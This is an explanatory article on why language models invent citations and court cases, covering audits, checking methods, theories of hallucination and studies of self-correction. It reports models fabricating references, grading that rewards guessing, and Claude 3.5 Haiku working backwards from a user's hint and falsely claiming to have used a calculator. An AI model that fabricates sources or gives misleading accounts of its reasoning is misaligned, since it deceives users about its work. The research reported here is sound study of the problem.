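Suppose a real paper has a title of 12 different words, and a model gives the right authors and year but omits the subtitle, leaving 7 words. The title scores 58, and the reference scores 0.6 × 58 + 20 + 20, or about 75. This is below the cut-off, so the reference counts as a hallucination, although any reader could find the paper. Suppose another model gives the full title with entirely wrong authors and the wrong year. That reference scores 60 and also fails, but *GhostCite* would accept it because its program compares only titles.

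| Faulty reference to a real paper | Xu and colleagues | Naser, cut-off 80 | Naser, cut-off 65 | Rao and Callison-Burch, every part correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitle missing | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Authors and year wrong | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Page numbers wrong | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Lowering Naser's cut-off to 65 reduces Claude Haiku 4.5's hallucination rate from 56.8% to 22.8%, and the range for all ten models becomes 9.3% to 23.8%. Naser had another model look up 75 references with scores between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. References with those scores made up 58% of those counted as hallucinations under the stricter cut-off. Only 6% of the failures resembled nothing in the databases. The lower rates are therefore a better estimate of how often the models cited works that don't exist, because the higher ones also include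 many careless references to real works.

The ranking also depends on the rule for what counts as a match. At the lower cut-off, GPT-5-nano drops from second place to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last. A headline such as "AI invents half its references" means little without the prompt, the subject and the matching rule.

### How many reach published papers

Authors can check a model's references before they submit a paper, so invented citations should be far less common in print than in model output. Researchers have tried to measure the rate in print in four audits.

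| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to The Lancet | Biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference | 1 in 2,828 (2023), 1 in 458 (2025), 1 in 277 (early 2026) |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | References with no matching title, above the level before language models | 146,932 in 2025 |
| Nature's news team | Publications with at least one reference that nobody could find | 65 of about 4,000 (2025) |
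| *GhostCite* | Conference papers with an untraceable or seriously wrong reference | 0.89% (average, 2020–2024), 1.61% (2025) |

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the Lancet letter in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they scanned 2.5 million open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software used the identifier attached to each reference to fetch a record, then compared the record's title with the one in the reference. If the titles differed, it applied several filters and then searched four databases for the title in the reference. The team counted the reference as an ordinary error if the search found that title and as fabricated if it didn't.

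The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Most of those papers had only one or two, but a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique had 18 among its 30 references. The invented references fit the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers when the team checked in February.

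The letter's headline figure is a twelvefold rise, while the share of affected papers rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 to 1 in 277. The twelvefold figure seems to count invented references instead of papers, so it would also reflect an increase in the number per paper.

This method is conservative. About 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, according to CIDRAP, but the team did not estimate how many it missed. It excluded references without a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology, and nearly a quarter of the 126 million references dropped out before the comparison. Those probably include many of the fabricated ones, since a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. The software could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier.

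Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles. They searched for each title in two large databases and then in Google Scholar. Some references have always failed such searches because of odd formatting or obscure journals, so the researchers measured the failure rate before language models came into wide use and counted only the excess above it.

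For example, if 1.5% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.8% had none now, the excess would be 3,000 in a million references. The method would attribute those 3,000 to language models, but it could not identify them among the 18,000 unmatched references. The total of 146,932 is therefore an estimate for the four collections together. It is also partly a projection, because the data end in August 2025 and the researchers assumed that the trend continued until December.

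By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. For PubMed Central alone, this came to 8,140 references in that month, apparently scaled up from the 10% of papers in the sample. That is twice what the Lancet team found in more than three years of papers from the same archive, mostly because the two teams used different methods. The Lancet team counted only references that could be looked up one by one, so its figure is a minimum. Zhao and colleagues include references without identifiers, but their estimate assumes that the old failure rate stayed the same, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate it.

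Naddaf and Quill report that Nature's news team, working with Grounded AI, a company that sells citation-checking software, screened more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the publications screened, and if that rate held everywhere, more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 would have such a reference. The rate is about seven times the Lancet figure for the same year, even though the team checked only the 100 most suspicious by hand. But not every invalid reference comes from a language model. *GhostCite* found that 0.89% of conference papers already had one in an average year between 2020 and 2024.

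Peer review stops some of these references and misses many others. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3% of the suspect references remained. Grounded AI's chief executive told Nature that its tool flags about ten times as many problems in submitted manuscripts as in published ones, which suggests that journals catch most of them. Both findings can be true because a journal can reject a manuscript full of invented references, while a paper it accepts keeps most of its reference list. Reviewers probably catch few invented references. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

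### What ties the rise to language models

The rise in invented citations only roughly matches the timing of language models' release. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but both Zhao and colleagues and the Lancet team date the sharpest rise to the middle of 2024. The Lancet letter points to the delay of 100 to 200 days between submission and publication, but that would explain a rise in 2023, not one a year later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came only after the arrival of research tools that compile references automatically. The conference papers examined in *GhostCite* show no clear change until 2025.

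Stronger evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who estimated how much authors in each branch of arXiv use language models from the wording of their abstracts. Branches with heavier use had more excess references (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with heavier use. The correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between branches, but wording is a rough measure of AI use, which would make any real link look weaker.

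The references also look machine-made. Their listed authors were 22% less likely than other cited authors to match any real researcher. When the names did match, they tended to belong to prominent people, with 58% more citations than the researchers named in comparable real references. Careless typing would not favour famous names, but a language model might, because those names appear thousands of times in its training data.

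Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of low-quality or fake papers, are another possible source. The Lancet team found some signs of them, including 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total, but it could not determine the cause of the overall rise. If paper mills were the main cause, the invented references should cluster in a small number of very bad papers. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references were unmatched. This looks more like ordinary researchers accepting a few suggestions from a language model without checking them. Paper mills may use language models too, so the two explanations overlap.

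In at least one case, an author has confirmed that a faulty reference came from a language model. Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers at the University of Toulouse, learned from Google Scholar that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference named Nature as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his work. According to Naddaf and Quill, a co-author explained that ChatGPT had helped find references and that this one was "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion". The journal corrected it in March 2026.

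### Invented cases in court

Models invent court decisions as well as papers. Among other examples, Zhao and colleagues list an April 2026 New York Times report in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing.

The best-known record of court cases involving AI hallucinations is a crowd-sourced database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin. It leaves out an unknown number of cases in which nobody noticed or reported the invention. It also doesn't show how many filings were written with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. The list may grow because lawyers are making more of these mistakes, because judges have started looking for them, or because more people know where to report them.

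In the US lawsuit *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. A judge who looked up five at random would have had a 25% chance of finding none of the invented cases, and looking up ten would have left a 5% chance. After finding one invented case, the court still has to look up all the others to know how many there are.

The 46 cases that did exist would need a different check, because a citation to a real case can still misquote it or misstate its holding (the point of law that the court decided). Both errors are legal versions of a non-supporting citation. Suppose a brief cites a real decision that dismissed a claim for being filed too late, but says that the court declared the contract void. A search would find the case, because the name, court and year are all correct. If the brief also quotes the decision, a clerk can search the text for those words. But a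 false holding may come without a quotation, and then someone has to read the decision and separate what the court decided from what it only described, such as an argument that it went on to reject.

Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common and harder to detect in legal filings than in science, which has better indexes. This is doubtful for invented cases, because court decisions are in searchable databases and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look them up, whereas nobody is paid to find fault with a paper's references. The prediction is more plausible for false holdings, since searching a database can't settle what a decision means.

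### How to check a reference

A careful reader could reasonably follow the Nature team's procedure. They first opened the link or DOI. If that failed, they searched the web for the title, and if that failed too, they searched the journal's archive. They called a reference invalid only if all three checks failed. A working link may lead to a different paper, so the title and authors on the page also need to match the reference.

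Software can do the early steps quickly, but many of its warnings are false alarms, mainly because invented references are rare in print. Suppose 50 of 100,000 references are invented, and a program catches all 50 but also flags 0.2% of the real ones. It then raises about 200 false alarms, so four out of five of its warnings are wrong. Real audits give similar results. The program used by Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 references in published papers. When 16 assistants spent about a month checking them, they found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites and other non-academic sources, and only 739 were invalid. An editor who relied on the program's warnings alone would have rejected papers mostly for unusual formatting.

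Databases are also becoming less reliable for checking citations. When a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar may create an entry for that work, which later searches will find. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers consistently citing the same title. An invented reference that enough authors had copied would pass this test, so their total may miss some.

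Naser suggests comparing the answers of several models. Titles given by only one of the ten models matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles given by at least three. Real papers tend to recur, while invented ones differ from one attempt to the next. This is a convenient first filter, but it favours famous works and throws out real papers that only one model gives.

Models are bad at judging whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues showed 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, while guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged 27% correctly. Scores that far below chance are odd, and something about the test may have misled the models, but the result gives no reason to trust them as checkers.

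It is safer not to let the model write the reference. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches a paper's official record from a bibliographic database. When the models revised their references to match these records, the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into very few parts that had been right. This only helps once the user has the right paper, since a work the model invented has no record to fetch.

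None of these checks catches a non-supporting citation. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented references are the "tip of the iceberg", and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated references are a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues likewise think that non-supporting citations are more common than invented ones, but neither they nor Hosseini have a count to prove it. Even authors don't always read what they cite. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 13 of the 75 researchers who used AI tools said they had cited papers suggested by AI without reading them.

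## Why does a model invent an authority instead of saying it has none?

A model that has no paper to cite could say so. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers have looked for the cause in how developers train and grade models, in what happens inside a model when a name looks familiar, and in models' habit of answering first and justifying the answer afterwards.

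### Why pretraining produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that writing valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from false ones. Any language model can serve as a judge of statements. A program looks up the probability that the model would write a given statement, and marks it valid if that probability is above a cut-off. Leaving out two correction terms that are usually small, the researchers prove that

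error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

where the judging test is an even mix of valid statements and randomly chosen false ones.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about and has no information on the other 20%. For those people, it can only give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364 (1 divided by the number of wrong dates), so the judge marks every date invalid and is wrong only about the true ones. Since true dates make up half the test, its error rate is half of 20%, or 10%. The formula then gives an error rate in writing of about 20% or more, as expected for a model that has to guess one birthday in five.

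One of the correction terms measures *calibration*, or how well a model's probabilities match outcomes. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because probabilities that are too high or too low make it worse at predicting text. A calibrated model that has no information about a person's birthday spreads its probability over the whole year. Software then picks one date, which looks as definite to the reader as any other answer. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be useless at predicting ordinary text.

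Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has to guess. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, then about 20% of later questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared. A pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

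The full theorem subtracts further terms that shrink as the training data grow. These terms would lower a 20% floor to about 8% with a million training examples and to about 19% with a billion.

### Assumptions and objections

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one correct answer, which is chosen at random and can be written in only one way. Real training text contains errors, which would tend to raise the model's error rate. The assumption of random answers fits birthdays fairly well but references poorly, because a paper's title is related to its subject and its authors' other work.

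References are also awkward for the theory in another way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, point out that authors publicise their papers on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Few references should therefore appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it means that the minimum error rate the theory derives from facts seen once does not explain the best-known kind of hallucination.

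The theory also applies only to pretrained models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable.

Another objection is that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no notion of truth beyond what the source documents contain (*Innovation*, 2026). If a model learned only from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even a true one. This objection applies less to the 2025 paper, because it lets "errors" be any set of false statements and assumes that everything in the training text is valid.

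Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, challenge the idea that missing knowledge is the main problem. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein until it adds that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model may still answer "Einstein" because so much text links him with relativity. On 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Models made many of these errors even when they gave the relevant facts correctly on their own.

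A gap in the training data can't explain those errors. Kalai and colleagues account for them by listing poor models as a separate cause, but the number of facts that appear only once in the data doesn't indicate how common these errors are. The test also made models choose between two names, so it shows wrong choices but not whether the models would have admitted to being unsure.

### How grading rewards guessing

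Training after pretraining could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because most benchmarks give no credit for that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know".

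The researchers propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. If the test is meant to reward only answers in which the model has confidence above *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score for a model that is 50% confident.

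| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | 0 |

With no penalty, the model should guess. At a threshold of 0.75, it loses a point on average by guessing, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3, the figure in the Nature version.)

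For the Nature version, the researchers tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple safeguard of having the model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if they disagree. The percentages of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
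|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero. (At zero, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained.)

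The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right.

This experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a useful safeguard. It doesn't show how often developers have rejected one for that reason. Benchmarks may not be the only source of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward model scores long, confident answers higher, training will push a model towards detailed fabrications. Language models used as judges can make this worse, since they often miss subtle errors in fluent text. Adding a penalty to a benchmark would not correct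 a judge that misses the error.

### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

The statistical theory describes the probabilities a model assigns without examining how it computes them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that tend to appear with a particular concept. They traced how these features influence each other in a simplified copy of the model, then tested the results by strengthening or weakening features in the original.

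When Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it did not recognise the name, and it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. When it was given only the start of a sentence to complete, without the format of a conversation, it wrote that he played pickleball. In a conversation, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and an unfamiliar name makes them more active. When Haiku was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku correctly replied "basketball".

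The researchers then strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin. Haiku stopped apologising and named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. This is good evidence that the features affect whether the model answers.

A model can recognise a name but lack the fact the user wants. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Karpathy is a well-known deep learning researcher, but he did not write that famous paper in the field. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study.

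On this account, a familiar name suppresses the model's default refusal, and the model then invents the most plausible title it can.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, independently found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. A small follow-up, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, gives an example of recognition without the right fact. In Arabic, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet changing its recognition features still had the usual effect.

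The explanation is incomplete even for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are the successes. They often had to change features by large amounts to see an effect. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. A larger model from 2026 may work differently.

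### Reasons written after the answer

Models also make up support for answers they have already given. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. The models had to decide whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a list of flights connected two cities. Each question takes several steps to work out, but more than 95% of the time both models began with "yes" or "no", before writing out any of the steps. That answer then stayed in the text, so an explanation had to agree with it to be coherent.

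GPT-3.5 got 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. In one case, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked about their false claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own and GPT-3.5 recognised 67%.

The prime number test is the weakest part of this evidence because every number in it was prime. A model that habitually answered "no" would have been wrong on the original question and right on the check. That habit can't explain the other two tests, where the models wrongly answered "yes" to the original question and the right answer to the check was "no".

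Telling the models to think step by step removed all the errors on senators and cut the error rate to 10% or less on primes and 30% or less on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining failures included false claims that it could recognise as false when it saw them separately. It was now committing itself at an early step in the working instead of at the first word. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) interprets this as an effect of learned associations, in which a false statement already in the text makes related false statements more likely. Reasoning models write their working first, so they should be less likely to justify a hasty "yes" or "no", but they can still build on an early mistake.

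A model's written working may also misrepresent how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, which it cannot do directly, and told it that the user had got 4. They could see inside the model that it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When they changed the user's figure, the working changed to arrive at the new one. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, Haiku did calculate the answer the way it described. The researchers chose these artificial examples because they already suspected what they would find, so the examples show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

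A model can produce a citation in the same backward way, first stating a theorem and then supplying a source for it, which may carry a real author's name. ChatGPT's "Quoted Theorem" in the First Proof trial fits this description, as it was essentially the result ChatGPT had been asked to prove, but nobody has traced how the model produced it.

### What happens when users demand references

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot) write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. A program compared the references with three databases of scholarly work. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims about concepts.

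This is a small study, and a database check can mistake a badly formatted reference for an invented one. But the result makes sense. If the instructions require a source for every claim, a model has to find one, drop the claim or invent one. OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT in the First Proof trial included a similar requirement, and the test by Xu and colleagues didn't let models explain that they had too few references. In all of these cases, a user could allow "no source found" as an answer.

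Looser instructions don't solve the problem, because they replace false references with a fault that a catalogue search can't expose. A user who counted only false references would conclude that the looser prompt had made the model more reliable, even if just as many of its claims were unfounded.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

The explanations are compatible, because pretraining could create the tendency to guess, grading could preserve it, and a familiar name could trigger it in a particular case. But they suggest different remedies. The table extends each explanation to situations that the original papers did not always test.

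| | Missing facts and rewards for guessing | Familiar names | Answering before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare sources | More errors as sources get rarer | Most errors when the author is famous and the work is not | No direct effect |
| Search tools | Fewer gaps, but guesses when a search fails | Most helpful if the model also searches for names it recognises | Most helpful if the search comes before the answer |
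| Rewards for abstaining | Fewer guesses | Fewer guesses if the model learns to separate a name from a fact | Little effect after the model has committed itself |

Results on rare sources partly support both of the first two explanations. Models fail more often on recent papers, which fits the first explanation because those papers have had less time to appear in training data. But Xu and colleagues also found many failures among references dated 2000, even though works of that age have had plenty of time to be repeated. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references tend to name prominent researchers. This fits the idea that familiar names suppress refusals, but a model that merely guesses common names would produce the same pattern.

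Search has not removed the errors either. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested with search still made many mistakes on recent papers, but they invented few details, so search may have prevented the worst errors. GPT-5 skipped the search almost only for highly cited papers. This suggests that whether the model recognizes a paper affects whether it searches, which would be risky for an obscure work by a famous author. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing, a scoring rule that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

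The effect of rewarding models for abstaining is hard to isolate because companies rarely publish how they do it. Models of similar general ability differ greatly in how often they guess. The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so the 86% must be a share of the remaining 43%. This means it answered about 37% of all the questions incorrectly and declined only about 6%. These figures are second-hand and cover models from the first half of 2026. If they are right, more capable models aren't automatically better at saying when they don't know, and differences in training are the most likely reason for the gap.

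Rewards for abstaining would probably help least with the errors that Hu and colleagues studied. A model that confuses two scientists may be quite confident in the wrong one, and a penalty for wrong answers only discourages answers the model is unsure of.

### Is it lying?

A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement the speaker believes to be false and makes to deceive. Most invented references don't clearly meet either condition. When Haiku credited Karpathy with the wrong paper, the features that normally accompany a known answer were active. This looks more like misplaced confidence than a concealed belief that the answer was false.

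Researchers have suggested other words. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that vary arbitrarily between attempts. DeepSeek's three birthdays for Kalai are a clear example. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam. The comparison fits the incentives well, but it suggests that the model knows it is bluffing, which a wrong answer alone can't establish.

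The case for "lying" is stronger when a model rejects its own claim elsewhere, as GPT-4 did with its false factors. But GPT-4 rejected them in a new conversation, where the question was simpler and it had no earlier answer to justify. It may not have recognised the error while writing the explanation.

When Haiku was asked for the cosine of 23423 without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without caring whether it is true. They saw no sign of a real calculation inside the model, though they could not rule one out. The claim about the calculator was false either way, but the study does not show that the model meant to deceive.

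## What happens when the mistake is pointed out?

A user who finds a false step or an invented citation usually points it out and asks for a new version. How much this helps the model depends on what the user tells it.

Suppose a user asks what a £100 share is worth after it falls by 50% and then rises by 50%. The model answers £100, saying that the rise cancels the fall. The user objects that the rise applies to a smaller amount. The model apologises and corrects its answer to £75. The user then asks how far the share must rise to get back to £100. The model replies that the share is 25% below its starting price, so it needs a 25% rise. But that would bring it only to £93.75, and it needs to rise by 33.3%. The second mistake is worded differently from the first but depends on the same false premise, that a rise and a fall of the same percentage cancel out.

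The user could have raised the problem in four ways, and recurrence after correction looks different in each.

| What the user does | Example | What counts as recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a check | "Please check your answer" | The model finds the error itself, and the error returns later |
| Says only that it is wrong | "That's wrong" | The model repeats the answer, or reaches a new one from the same premise |
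| Says what is wrong | "A 50% rise doesn't undo a 50% fall" | The premise returns, in the same words or others |
| Gives the right answer | "It's £75" | The model accepts £75 but uses the old premise in a later step |

If a model misses an error when checking its answer, that is a failure of self-correction but not a recurrence, because nobody has pointed the error out. Including the right answer in the correction can hide a recurrence, since the model can copy "£75" without changing anything else. A test that marks only the final number would count that as a successful correction.

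### Asking for a check

Early research on self-checking was discouraging. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, credits Huang and colleagues, whose work first appeared in 2023, with showing that models' feedback on their own answers suffers without "oracle labels", meaning outside information about which answers are wrong. Such labels can make self-correction look better than it is. If a researcher asks for a revision only when the first answer is wrong, the model never gets the chance to spoil a right one. Other studies that Tsui cites traced the weakness to models' difficulty in detecting errors and finding where they are. By 2024 there was enough of this work for Kamoi and colleagues to publish a critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*

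Those findings leave open whether a model fails to correct an error because it can't recognise it or because it doesn't check for it. To distinguish these explanations, Tsui put the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, Tsui wrote "The answer is 3" into the model's own reply and let the model continue. In the paper's example, the model corrected the user but ended its own reply without correcting the error.

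Tsui calls the difference a *blind spot* and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in users' messages and 28 of the same 100 in its own replies has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). If it corrects the same number in both, the blind spot is zero.

The test used 286 trivial questions with simple wrong answers, 1,313 school word problems with a mistake planted in the working, and 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes a model had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The average was similar, 62.8%, on problems about logic and tracking objects.

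Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better on their own errors than on the user's. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off, recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on.

Tsui points out that the 64.5% doesn't measure how often models miss their own errors in everyday use, because the test presented somebody else's mistakes as the model's own. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or failed to use it.

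The two versions differ in other ways besides whose error it is. When the user's message ends with a wrong answer, it invites a comment, and the model begins a new reply. When the error is the model's own, the model is already partway through a reply and nobody has asked for a check. The design can't separate these effects. When a user actually complains, the model begins a new reply, so the blind spot could be smaller in ordinary conversation.

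### "Are you sure?"

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, studied what happens when the user does speak up. Linguists use the word *repair* for the ways people fix trouble in a conversation, such as asking "Are you sure?" The researchers gave five models 2,511 mathematics word problems that have an answer and 2,600 that don't, usually because a necessary fact is missing or makes no sense. They then followed up each reply in three separate ways:

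- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that … is correct?", with the model's answer filled in
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The researchers chose 36 because it was close to the middle of the range of right answers but was not the right answer to any of the problems. None of the follow-ups identified the mistake or gave the right answer, so the study covers only vague complaints and one misleading one.

The table gives the results for problems that have an answer. The ranges run across the three follow-ups.

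| Model | Right at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 95% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4 usually repeated their wrong answers. GPT-4o did so 72% to 73% of the time, and many of its other replies gave a new wrong answer. Claude repeated a wrong answer 57% to 59% of the time, but it initially got only about 50 of these problems wrong, so its correction rates represent between 6 and 12 corrected problems.

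The models did much worse on problems with no answer, where the right reply is to say so. All five were right less than half the time at first. About 70% of Claude's wrong replies and 60% of GPT-4o's mentioned the difficulty but gave a number anyway, though the program that counted these replies was only 75% accurate. The same happened with SaliTrap's impossible requests, where a model could notice a problem and still answer as though there were none.

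There is much less evidence about corrections that say exactly what is wrong. Lachenmaier and colleagues describe research on this as scarce, and cite a 2023 study by Balaraman and colleagues which found that GPT models often failed to take up a user's correction in later turns. None of the studies here gave a model an explicit correction and then counted how often it returned to the same premise. Users often complain about mistakes that return after correction, like the share-price one, but there is no reliable figure for how often this happens.

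### Giving up a right answer

A model can also abandon a correct answer when someone questions it. When challenged, DeepSeek's model corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned 31% to 43% of its correct ones.

Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers the model fixes and *d* the share of right answers it drops, then

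change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *d*

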